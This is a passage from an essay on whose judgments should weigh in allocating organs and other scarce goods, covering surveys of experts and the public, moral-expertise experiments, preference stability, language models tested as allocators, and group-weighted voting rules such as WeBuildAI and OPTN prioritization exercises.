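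Overall, 69.2% of participants found AI acceptable for allocating livers, and 87.2% agreed that a transplant committee should be able to override it. Participants divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker and gave the most to accuracy, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability and empathy. However, 10.5% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were used. The researchers point out that a 10% fall in donations would do serious harm, so majority approval doesn't show that such a program would save lives.

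### The people who build AI

Similar comparisons exist for AI in general. In the older one, *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) asked three groups of Americans to choose the five most important of 12 values for AI systems. After removing inattentive respondents, they had 516 people from a sample that matched the census, 607 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online and often label data for AI) and 140 people who worked on AI.

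Among the public, 76% put safety in their top five values, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers largely agreed, though fewer of them chose accountability. AI practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often. Practitioners also tended to give lower ratings than the public when rating values one at a time in particular settings, such as a clinic or a film-streaming service.

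The groups agreed much more when they had to choose between two values. Most people in all three groups put safety before both autonomy and transparency, and privacy before performance. They disagreed mainly about whether to put fairness or performance first. The public was almost evenly split, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness.

Practitioners were more liberal and better educated than the other respondents, which may explain why they favoured fairness more. After the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, practitioners no longer differed clearly from the public in how they weighed fairness against performance, whereas liberals still favoured fairness more than conservatives did. Familiarity with machine learning also made no clear difference. Even after these adjustments, practitioners rated privacy, safety and several other values lower than the public did.

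Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, and the rest worked at one large technology company, so a different sample of 140 practitioners might have had different politics. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study of people who build AI agents, adds that the earlier survey revealed little about why respondents ranked values as they did. A practitioner may rate safety lower because she cares less about it or because she thinks a film recommendation can't hurt anyone.

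### Different beliefs or different values

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, come closer to separating the two. They showed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them from Germany, short statements about AI in ten years' time, such as "AI decides on medical treatments." Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, judging how likely the development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true. The last question lets people who think a development is impossible still say that it would be welcome.

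On a scale from −100 to +100 for how good the AI developments would be, experts gave an average rating of −4.0 and the public −19.7. One of the wider gaps was on medical treatment, which experts rated +38.5 and the public −15.1. Both groups disliked AI administering justice, the public (−43.3) more than experts (−12.3). Their ratings were close on AI deciding about people's deaths, at −58.0 for experts and −51.4 for the public.

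Still, the two groups ranked the developments in much the same order. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between their ratings of good and bad was 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. They agreed less about how likely the developments were, with a correlation of 0.73.

Brauner and colleagues also estimated how each group turned risks and benefits into an overall verdict. With all ratings on the same scale, the results were:

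experts: value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

The same increase in risk lowers the public's verdict almost twice as much as the experts'. The researchers conclude that the groups weigh risks and benefits differently, which would be a difference in values.

But the formulas imply that the average gap would disappear if the public saw the same risks and benefits as the experts, even if everyone kept their own weights. Experts on average rated risk at 19.3 and benefit at 15.3, while the public rated them at 34.7 and −5.2. Putting the experts' ratings into the public's formula gives a verdict of about +0.2, slightly better than the experts' own −4.0. Putting the public's ratings into the experts' formula gives about −20.1, almost the same as the public's own −19.7. Brauner and colleagues' second analysis, which compared statements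 instead of people, also found nearly equal weights for risk.

The dispute may still be partly about values. Whether a technology is useful is partly a value judgment, and people who dislike it for moral reasons may therefore rate it as riskier. In both groups, people who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk, and the link was much stronger among the public. The public may also be right about some of the risks, especially since people were asked about risks to themselves. A computer scientist with a secure job and a clerk can rate their own risk differently and both be right.

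McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern in 2024 Pew Research Center surveys of 5,410 U.S. adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The widest gaps were in predictions. 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. 76% of the experts expected to benefit personally, compared with 24% of the public.

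The differences were much smaller on what people wanted. Among the public, 55% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 57% of the experts. In both groups, 55% were highly worried about biased decisions, and more than half worried that government would regulate too little rather than too much. But 57% of the public and only 37% of the experts were highly concerned that AI would weaken connections between people. That could be another difference in prediction, or the experts may mind the loss less, and the question doesn't separate these two explanations.

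The experts also disagreed among themselves. Among men, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of women. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked at companies. McClain and colleagues warn that their figures represent only the experts who responded. A government appointing AI experts to a committee could get quite different advice depending on where it recruits them.

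### Patients or the public in health economics

Health economists have argued for decades over whether patients or the general public should judge how bad an illness is. The choice affects which treatments a health service pays for, because many services compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) they produce. QALYs are calculated by multiplying each year of life by a number for the person's health, where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

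One way to find the number for dialysis, called the time trade-off, is to ask people how many years in full health would be as good as ten years on dialysis. Someone who answers six values dialysis at 0.6.

Suppose life with a transplanted kidney has a value of 0.8, and a transplant replaces ten years of dialysis. If life on dialysis has a value of 0.6, the transplant gains 10 × (0.8 − 0.6), or 2 QALYs. If dialysis has a value of 0.4, the transplant gains 4 QALYs. The worse people think an illness is, the more a treatment that relieves it appears to achieve, and the less a treatment that extends life with it appears to achieve. Ten more years on dialysis yield 6 QALYs at the higher value and 4 at the lower one.

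The value given to a health state can depend on whether patients or the public are asked. In a 1978 Canadian survey, *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public*, David Sackett and George Torrance found that the public valued life on dialysis at about 0.4, while dialysis patients valued it at nearly 0.6. But when Dolders and colleagues pooled a number of studies in 2006, they found no significant difference between patients and the public overall. In a 2010 review, Peeters and Stiggelbout found that patients gave higher values with some methods of asking but not with others.

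The health economist Paul Dolan titled a 1999 article on the dispute *Whose Preferences Count?* The main argument for asking patients is that they know what the illness is like. Healthy people who imagine dialysis tend to think of the hours attached to a machine and forget the rest of the week. They also underestimate how well patients adapt by getting used to an illness and rebuilding their lives around it.

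Supporters of asking the public reply that the taxpayers who fund the service should decide what it insures them against. They also doubt that patients' adaptation to illness should always count. A patient may rate her life highly because she has found new things to enjoy, or because she has stopped hoping to travel or work. In the second case, her rating would make a cure look less valuable because she had resigned herself to being ill. Patients might also exaggerate how bad their illness is if they knew their answers would affect funding, though the dialysis figures suggest they usually don't.

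The argument from taxpayers' interests is a good reason to let the public decide how much to spend on health, or whether to put the sickest first. It is a weaker reason to prefer the public's opinion of what dialysis is like. People who buy insurance want it to cover what would really be bad for them, and they cannot choose well if they are wrong about what illness is like.

Official practice in most countries favours the public. NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service in England on which treatments to fund, prefers patients to describe their own health on a standard questionnaire about matters such as mobility and pain. It then applies values from a representative sample of the British public. In 1996, an expert panel in the United States also recommended using the general community's preferences. Sweden's Dental and Pharmaceutical Benefits Agency instead prefers values from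 people who have the condition.

NICE's method takes facts from patients and values from the public, but it doesn't fully separate the two. When healthy people say that ten years of severe pain are worth four good ones, they are both guessing what those years would be like and judging how much that matters. One way to separate the guess from the judgment is to tell some respondents how people with the illness usually adapt, then ask them again. If their values rise to the patients' level, the original gap came mostly from mistaken forecasts. If their values stay low, the public probably cares about something that patients' ratings leave out, such as the plans a person had to give up.

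## Whose moral judgments are more reliable

Doctors and the public may agree on the facts about two patients but disagree about who should get a kidney. An official might then ask which group judges moral questions better. Researchers have no agreed set of correct answers to check judgments against, so they have mostly looked for signs of bad judgment, such as answers that change with the order of the questions. They have tested philosophers and lay people this way, but have hardly tested doctors.

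### The dispute over moral experts

The philosopher Peter Singer made the best-known case for moral expertise in his 1972 article "Moral Experts." Many philosophers at the time thought that their job was to analyse moral language and that they had no special ability to tell people what to do. Singer replied that reaching a sound moral conclusion is hard because it takes information about the situation, a clear grasp of moral concepts, and the ability to spot a bad argument. Philosophers train in concepts and arguments for years, and their jobs give them time to gather facts and think. He therefore expected them to reach sound conclusions more often than people without that training or time.

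Singer's claim doesn't require philosophers to be unusually good people or to have a special moral sense. He distrusts anyone's immediate reactions to particular cases, including philosophers'. Savulescu and colleagues quote his view that these reactions probably come from sources such as discarded religions and "warped views of sex and bodily functions," and that we would do best to forget about them. His argument also doesn't clearly favour philosophers over transplant doctors in kidney allocation, because a philosopher may know nothing about dialysis, even though the doctors usually lack training in moral argument. An ethicist who had spent years in a transplant unit would come closest to his description.

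The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt doubts that reasoning has this much influence. He argues that people usually reach a moral judgment by intuition and then look for arguments to support it. If philosophers do the same, their training may mainly make them better at defending what they already believed. But Haidt accepts that some people can reason their way to a conclusion that contradicts their first reaction, and philosophers seem more likely than most to do so.

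David Archard, also a philosopher, argued against giving philosophers special authority in "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011). He points out that modern moral philosophers ultimately base their theories on common-sense judgments. If a theory implied that people may torture others for fun, most philosophers would reject the theory. Ordinary people already know these judgments and live by them, so philosophers cannot claim to know them better. Archard allows that philosophers may have a limited expertise in developing common sense into a full set of moral views, but he still thinks that other people should not defer to them, for reasons of personal autonomy and democracy.

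The argument about common sense is convincing for easy cases, where philosophers and everyone else agree, but weaker for hard ones. Everyone can add, but mathematicians know things about numbers that other people don't. Common sense supports helping both the most urgent patients and those who would gain the most years, and gives little guidance when these aims conflict. Someone who has worked through the consequences of each principle may well judge such conflicts better. The argument about deference doesn't have this weakness, because it would apply even if philosophers did judge better.

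Another difficulty is that nobody can check who the moral experts are. We can identify a good chess player by her results and a good weather forecaster by whether her forecasts come true, but we have no such test for moral judgments. For example, some bioethicists reject "sickest first," which most lay people and doctors in the Swiss survey accepted. Which group someone thinks is wrong will depend on which group they already trust. Archard did not think this problem was enough to rule out moral expertise, and it doesn't make all moral opinions equally good. But an official who appoints an ethicist can check her training and arguments, not whether her past judgments were correct.

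Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, add that moral expertise is unlikely to develop to a high standard without a test. People improve at a skill by finding out when they make mistakes. A doctor who overestimates how long patients will live eventually learns this from their deaths, but an ethicist who persuades a hospital to give too much weight to age may never learn that the advice was bad.

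Consistency is a partial test of reliability. If someone gives two conflicting answers to the same question, at least one must be wrong, even if we don't know which. Inconsistency can therefore show that a supposed expert is no more reliable than other people in at least one respect. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily a good one, since someone could consistently give the kidney to the taller patient.

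### Philosophers and a runaway boxcar

In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Daily Nous, 2021), Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann describe the "expertise defense," which philosophers once used against experiments showing that irrelevant details affect people's judgments about philosophical cases. Until the early 2010s, almost all the participants were lay people, so philosophers could reply that the results showed nothing about trained experts.

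Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, presented moral scenarios in varying order to philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. The order affected the judgments of all three groups to a similar degree.

*Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) reports a larger experiment, which gave philosophers a better chance to avoid the effect by using cases most would recognise. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was to flip a switch that diverts the boxcar towards one person, as in the trolley case. The other was to put someone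 in its path, either by pushing a hiker or by dropping a person through a trap door.

Participants who saw the switch first gave it an average rating of 3.2, on the good side of neutral. Those who had just judged pushing or dropping someone gave it 4.2, slightly on the bad side. The difference is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is fairly large given that the switch case itself didn't change. Order also affected how many people gave the same rating to flipping the switch and pushing the hiker, with 24% doing so when the switch came first and 45% when it came second. Philosophers showed these effects about as strongly as everyone else.

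The participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease that would otherwise kill 800 people. One response would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving all 800. Other participants read the same options in terms of deaths, so 600 people would die for certain under the safe option. In the first such question they saw, 32% of philosophers took the gamble when the options mentioned people saved, and 79% when they mentioned people dying. The figures for the other academics were 43% and 83%.

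Philosophy professors who specialised in ethics did no better. When the two boxcar cases were presented in one order, 26% of them rated the cases equally, compared with 56% in the other order. Philosophers who already knew the problems, claimed expertise in them or had a stable opinion about them were swayed just as easily by the order. These subgroups were too small to rule out a modest advantage, but the comparison between all philosophers and the other academics would very probably have detected even a fairly small one.

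Readers' answers could reasonably differ if they took "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200 and "600 will die" to mean at least 600, because they would then be answering different questions. But they should then have read the next question the same way, and the wording had less effect there.

These results cast more doubt on philosophers' verdicts about particular cases, which Singer also distrusts, than on their use of principles and arguments. In the 2012 study, order also affected how many philosophers accepted the general principle that it is worse to harm someone as a means than as a side effect, with 62% accepting it after one order and 46% after the other. If this happened regularly, it would weaken Singer's argument too. But in the larger study the figures were 59% and 62%, so order made no clear difference. Neither experiment tested people with ample time to gather the facts and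 think about a problem, which is the situation Singer had in mind.

Horvath and Wiegmann later ran a large online study of five well-known biases in lay people and expert moral philosophers, as Daily Nous reports. In one scenario, a shark is swimming towards five people, and the question is worded in terms of either the people saved or the people killed. The philosophers showed some of the biases too, though sometimes slightly less than lay people, so training in ethics may help a little. Philosophers may also have biases of their own. Tobia and two colleagues found that both philosophers and lay people judged an act differently when they imagined doing it themselves, by about the same amount but in opposite directions.

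None of these experiments set out to test doctors or health policy makers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to change their answer when "saved" became "die," and a review of many such experiments that found no clear difference between types of participant. Doctors get feedback on their medical predictions, so they may well judge a patient's chances more reliably than philosophers or lay people. But nobody can tell them afterwards whether they were right to put prognosis before urgency. Anyone who surveys doctors should therefore vary the order of the questions, as Freedman and colleagues did with lay people.

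### The same patients for two weeks

A survey that asks each question once cannot show whether people would give the same answer on another day. To test this, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked paid online participants to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session's 60 questions included the same six pairs of patients, with the patients and their features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The analysis covers 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second, where the repeated pairs appeared twice per session.

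In the second study, participants chose the same patient at least 99% of the time when one was clearly the stronger candidate. They were less consistent on three pairs that divided the group. In one of these, patient A would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. Patient B would gain 20 years and be able to work longer hours, but had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. On average, participants went against their own more common choice about 14% of the time. Only five of the 52 were consistent on all six pairs.

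Their answers were far from random. Someone who answered 20 times by flipping a coin would go against their more common choice about 41% of the time, rather than 50%, because chance usually makes one side come up more often. But 14% is still a high rate of inconsistency for decisions about who gets a kidney.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. Participants took longer when they went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds on the pair described above, compared with 9.1 when they kept to it. They changed their answers most often when the weights implied by their choices scored the two patients almost equally. Someone who finds two patients equally deserving can pick either one without being confused. The changes are still a problem for researchers, who learn the most about how a person weighs one feature against another from close calls, and nothing from pairs in which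 one patient is better in every way.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained programs to predict people's choices. In the second study, programs trained on different sessions of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with about 73% for programs trained on different people. This small gap understates how consistent people are, because each same-person program learned from only one session, while the others learned from all of a person's sessions and so had much more data. Even for an invented person who always followed a fixed rule, the predictions of programs trained on separate sessions matched only about 89% of the time.

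*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Depending on the pair, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, so the earlier result was not due to a small sample. Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their early answers are better evidence of their views if they were getting tired, but their later answers are better evidence if they were working out what mattered to them. The researchers can't tell which happened from the choices alone, so they recommend collecting people's reasons too.

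These changes are a serious problem for a program that imitates one particular doctor or patient. In the larger study, such programs made errors 16 percentage points more often for the less consistent participants than for the more consistent ones. In a survey of the public, however, random changes largely cancel out. Suppose 54% of people really prefer patient A, and everyone gives the opposite answer 14% of the time. The survey will show about 53% in favour of A (0.54 × 0.86 + 0.46 × 0.14), which is slightly lower but still a majority.

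In the example from Boerstler and colleagues, Patient A got about 53% of the choices, but 52 participants are too few to establish such a narrow majority. A larger sample would solve that problem, but it would not correct for influences that push many people the same way, such as a news story about a prisoner who received a transplant.

Neither study tested doctors. Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might change their answers for different reasons or to a different extent.

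### How lay people reach a decision

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public, asking them to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing allocation rules and to explain their choices between pairs of patients. Some compared patients by adding up points with a fixed weight for each feature, as researchers often assume people do. But ten treated at least one feature in a way that a fixed weight cannot capture.

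One participant considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, because losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Others counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, since the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live 5 to 10 years on average. Some cared about dependents only if the dependents, or the patient, were young.

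Suppose a woman thinks that having dependents, however many, should count as much as four extra years of waiting for a kidney. A model with fixed weights might count each dependent as two years. It would then choose a childless patient over a mother of one who has waited three years less, although the woman would choose the mother. It would also choose a mother of two over a mother of one who has waited a year longer, although the woman would choose the mother of one. A higher weight per dependent would correct the first choice but cause more mistakes like the second.

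This is more a weakness of the models than of the people. Considering only whether someone has dependents is at least as defensible as giving each child the same number of points. Flexible programs can learn such patterns, and one kind predicted about 89% of each participant's choices in the second study by Boerstler and colleagues. But these programs are harder for a committee to read and correct than a list of weights.

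The interviews also contain signs of unreliable judgment. During the interviews, four participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said that hours of work after the transplant should not count, then used them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six lacked confidence in some of their decisions, and several participants wanted more information about the patients. If people guess at missing facts, they may guess differently on another day, which could explain some of the changes in the surveys. Doctors would have the same difficulty with such short descriptions, though they would know better what to ask.

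### Whether reflection helps

Supporters of citizens' juries expect people to judge better once they have heard the evidence and thought about it. In a 2015 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman measured the effect of thinking by itself. They randomly assigned half the participants to a reflection group and asked them to consider arguments on both sides and how they would respond if the case were different or described differently. This group had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. Their median time on the first boxcar case was 98 seconds, twice that of the other participants.

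The extra thought changed people's answers, with 39% of the reflection group rating the two boxcar cases equally, compared with 54% of the others. But it did not make the answers more reliable, because order and wording influenced both groups about equally. The instructions practically told participants to imagine the other wording, yet this made no detectable difference to these effects for philosophers or for the other academics.

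Thinking alone for a minute and a half is a poor substitute for a weekend of evidence and discussion, and people with graduate degrees may respond to either differently from the wider public. The experiment also couldn't show whether information helps, because all the participants already knew who would live and die. The interviewees who learned how long people survive on dialysis, however, did use the figure immediately. Discussion might reduce order effects if group members had started from different cases. A good test would assign people at random to a citizens' jury or to no jury, then check whether order and wording affect the jurors less than the others.

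### What counts against both groups

Order and wording affected the judgments of philosophers and people without philosophical training about equally in the same experiments, and brief reflection did not reduce these effects. These findings therefore count equally against both groups. No group's moral judgments, including those of doctors, can be checked against a set of known correct answers.

Researchers have measured changes in answers over two weeks only in lay people, so these changes are a reason to ask the public more than once, but not to ask doctors instead. An official who wants to exclude the public for inconsistency should first ask transplant doctors to judge the same pairs of patients several times. Whatever the result, doctors would still know more about the medical facts.

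### Language models as a third judge

A language model might seem to avoid some of these faults, since it doesn't tire and can answer the same question thousands of times. Dickerson and colleagues found that models answered more uniformly than people. They asked several models to choose between kidney patients in 14 pairs, presenting each pair to each model 60 times. Human participants chose the less popular patient in 17% of their answers, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models.

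This doesn't show that a model is more consistent than a person, because the human figure reflects disagreement among many people, while each model's figure shows how much one program varies. A single person might also vary little, as participants in the study by Boerstler and colleagues did on easy pairs. But Dickerson and colleagues have a good reason for their comparison, since a hospital that used a model would probably consult the same one repeatedly, and patients would always get the same verdict on questions that divide the public.

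The models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate. On pairs that had divided the participants in the stability study, most models often chose the patient favored by the minority of participants. They gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work, and less to waiting time and obesity. Some also applied strict priorities. Two DeepSeek models always preferred a 30-year-old to a 70-year-old, regardless of their drinking habits or other health problems. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always preferred the lighter drinker. The 289 people in the original kidney survey also tended to put age first, but made exceptions.

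A model or a bioethicist can disagree with the majority without being wrong. But these strict priorities contradict one another, so at most one of them can be right. Other people can also examine a bioethicist's published arguments, while a bare choice between two patients comes with no argument to examine.

Dickerson and colleagues also let people and models flip a coin to choose between the patients. People used this option fairly evenly across the questions, while the models rarely did, even when the researchers reworded the option as a need for more information. A doctor who received a firm recommendation from such a model could not tell whether the case was easy or would split the public.

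Training on human choices helped somewhat. The researchers took 40 choices from each of 132 people, trained four smaller models on the first 30 and tested them on the last ten. The best model predicted 77% of the test choices, up from 58% before training. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of questions about the patients, did about as well at 78%. When people could also choose the coin flip, the trained models learned to choose it too, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a firm choice.

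A model trained in this way imitates the 132 people, including any biases in their answers, so its judgments are no longer a third opinion. Newer models may be less rigid and express doubt more often, but an official could not check their moral judgments any better than he or she could check a philosopher's.

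## How groups are weighted in one decision rule

An official who cannot show whether doctors or the public judge moral questions better may decide to count both. The easiest way is to pool everyone's answers. Suppose 20 transplant doctors and 900 lay people choose between two kidney patients. The doctors have 20 of the 920 votes, or 2.2%. Even if all 20 agree, their choice wins only if fewer than 460 lay people prefer the other patient.

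Lay people are easier to recruit than transplant doctors, so giving each participant equal weight settles the dispute in the public's favour, even if nobody intended or argued for that. An official who recruited mainly through hospitals would likewise settle it in the doctors' favour.

### Giving each group a share

The official could instead score the patients separately for each group and then combine the scores:

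combined score = w × public score + (1 − w) × expert score

The number w, between 0 and 1, is the public's share of the decision. The table gives an invented example with three patients. Each group's scores in it add up to 1.

| Patient | Public score | Expert score | Combined, w = 0.1 | Combined, w = 0.3 | Combined, w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.435 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
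| C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.230 |

The public likes A best and the experts like A least, so A's combined score rises as w grows. A's combined score is 0.25 + 0.25w and C's is 0.30 − 0.10w. These are equal when 0.35w = 0.05, so A overtakes C at w = 1/7. B's combined score is 0.45 − 0.15w, so A overtakes B at w = 1/2.

If there is one kidney, B gets it whenever the public's share, w, is below a half, whether that share is 10% or 40%. If there are two, B gets one at any value of w, and A gets the other once w passes 1/7. The same share can therefore give the public very different amounts of power, depending on the number of organs.

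A group's influence also depends on how far apart its scores are. If the experts rank the patients in the same order but score them 0.32, 0.35 and 0.33, A overtakes B at a w of only about 0.13. The experts have lost most of their influence without changing their ranking or their share. If the scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, any group whose members disagree with one another will lose influence this way, because disagreement brings its scores closer together. The gaps between scores hardly mattered in the kidney simulations by Freedman and colleagues, where the scores only broke ties, but in a weighted sum the gaps can decide who gets the kidney.

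Using only each group's ranking avoids this problem. Under the Borda rule, a group's favourite among three patients gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. But A then overtakes B only at w = 2/3. If the public has a 60% share, B therefore wins under the Borda rule and A wins under the other scoring method, so the effect of a share depends on how the groups' scores are calculated.

Giving a small group a large weight also makes the result less reliable statistically. If the 20 doctors together count as much as the 900 lay people, each doctor counts as much as 45 lay people. When 60% of a random sample of 20 doctors prefer one patient, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, compared with about 3 points for 900 lay people. The result therefore depends heavily on which doctors happened to answer, a problem that can be remedied by asking more doctors.

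### Programs that vote on people's behalf

An organ exchange cannot convene 920 people every time a kidney arrives. Noothigattu and colleagues' *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* describes a program for driverless cars that applies preferences learned from people's past choices, so nobody has to vote on a new dilemma. The program gave all 1.3 million Moral Machine voters the same weight, so a thousand ethicists among them would have had less than 0.1% of the influence.

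Two members of that team later helped to build a system that gave the groups unequal weights. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Staff called dispatchers choose an organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, to receive each donation, and a volunteer delivers it. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations. Dispatchers often chose whichever organisation was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations.

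The charity wanted a program that would spread the food more fairly, but its stakeholders had different interests. Short drives suit the volunteers, but the neediest recipients are often far from donors, who tend to be in wealthier areas. The researchers recruited three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one). The researchers described possible recipients by eight factors that stakeholders had mentioned in earlier research, including travel time, neighbourhood poverty rate and weeks since the last donation.

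Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. A program then used a statistical model closely related to Bradley-Terry to estimate how much weight that person gave to each factor. Many participants also wrote their own scoring rule, giving points to each factor. They then saw where their rule and the statistical model gave different results, and chose which one should vote on their behalf.

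Lee and colleagues report that 15 participants got as far as choosing between a rule they had written and a model learned from their answers. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule. One man kept his rule although it predicted 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles and didn't trust his case-by-case choices. A staff member favoured poverty and income when she wrote her rule, but travel time when she compared organisations, because the comparisons reminded her of daily operations. She decided that the learned model was closer to what mattered in practice. The way experts are asked can therefore change their votes before those votes are weighted.

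### Shares that the participants chose

All but one participant thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, their proposals gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Thirteen of 15 gave the staff the largest share because the staff ran the operation and knew the whole system. Fourteen put donors last or joint last because donors have no further part in the process once the food leaves their building, and the donors agreed.

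The researchers divided each group's votes equally among its members. The three employees together had 46 of the 100 votes, or about 15 each. Each recipient representative had 3, and each donor had fewer than 2. If every person had counted equally, the employees would have had 13% of the votes instead of 46%.

For each donation, every participant's model ranks all available organisations, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. A dispatcher sees the top 12 and each group's average ranking, then makes the final choice.

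Lee and colleagues tested the program on 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated over five months in 2018:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Share of donations going to the half of organisations that received least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index, where 0 is perfect equality and 100 means one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
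| Median poverty rate of the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance of a delivery | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

In the simulation, spreading the food more widely did not require longer drives. A live program might do less well, because the simulation applied only some of the constraints that dispatchers face.

The figures also don't show whether 46, 24, 19 and 11 were good shares. They compare the program with human dispatchers, who tended to remember organisations they had recently used, and not with the same program under equal votes. Much of the greater equality could have come from the program considering every organisation each time. Choosing organisations at random gave a Gini index of 32, which was even more equal.

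The shares may not have mattered much, because the groups largely agreed. All of them ranked distance among their top three factors and preferred poorer areas. The main difference was that staff gave travel time and the time since the last donation much more weight than anything else, while the other groups treated most factors as about equally important. Giving staff a larger share therefore favours shorter drives. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food, though she still thought the program was fair.

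Modelling the groups separately was useful for more than voting. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about driving time, but the volunteers' models showed more varied priorities. This made one employee wonder whether she had been hearing only from the people who complained.

The clients who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. These reasons are understandable, but participants could divide the votes only among groups the researchers had already invited. If people with more at stake should have more influence, as is usually argued, the clients should have had a large share of the votes.

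### Seats on a simulated jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the system's designer decide how much weight each group gets. The method starts with examples labelled by people from different groups, such as online comments rated as acceptable or offensive. A program learns to predict how each person would label a new example. The designer then specifies a jury by choosing how many seats go to people with particular characteristics.

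The program fills the jury's seats by drawing people at random from the specified groups, predicts each juror's answer and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many juries and reports the median of the averages, so that no single draw decides the result.

Setting each group's share of seats has the same effect as setting w. Suppose a designer gives doctors four of 12 seats and lay people eight. If the program predicts that every doctor would rate a treatment 0.9 and every lay person 0.3, each jury's average is (4 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.3) / 12, or 0.5. The weighted rule with w = 2/3 gives the same answer. The average doesn't depend on whether the original collection contained 20 doctors or 2,000, although with only 20, the same few people would fill the doctors' seats repeatedly.

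This makes the designer's choice explicit. In a pool of unlabelled votes, people may not notice that doctors have 2.2% of the influence, but a designer who gives doctors no seats on the jury has to enter a zero for them. Other people can rerun the program with a different jury and see whether the answer changes. But the method does not determine which jury is right, and a designer could try several and keep the one with the most convenient verdict.

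### Whose priorities count for American organs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating organs from deceased donors in the United States, has asked people nationwide for their value judgments. Its older rules sort patients into ordered classes, so nobody in a lower class can come before anyone in a higher one. The OPTN has been replacing these classes with a composite allocation score, which adds up points for features such as medical urgency, blood type and distance from the donor. A feature's weight sets the maximum number of points a patient can get for it.

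To help set the weights, the OPTN invited anyone with an interest to compare features in pairs. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Livers and Intestines* (Cafarella and McDermott, 2023) describes the liver version. Participants saw 15 pairs of patients who differed only in the features named, such as a child and someone who had waited a long time. They chose which patient should have priority and rated how much more important that patient's feature was, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important). Analysts converted the ratings into weights.

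The lung exercise had 196 participants and the pancreas exercise had 390. The table shows who took part in the kidney and liver exercises. The kidney data come from Larkin (2022), *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*.

| Role | Kidney, 2022 (431 people) | Liver, 2023 (1,033 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 39.8% |
| Patients (for livers, also caregivers) | 10% | 41.5% |
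| Staff of organizations that recover organs | 8% | 5.7% |
| Laboratory professionals | 6% | 0.4% |
| Other medical or research professionals | 11% | not a category |
| General public (for kidneys, also others) | 1% | 12.6% |

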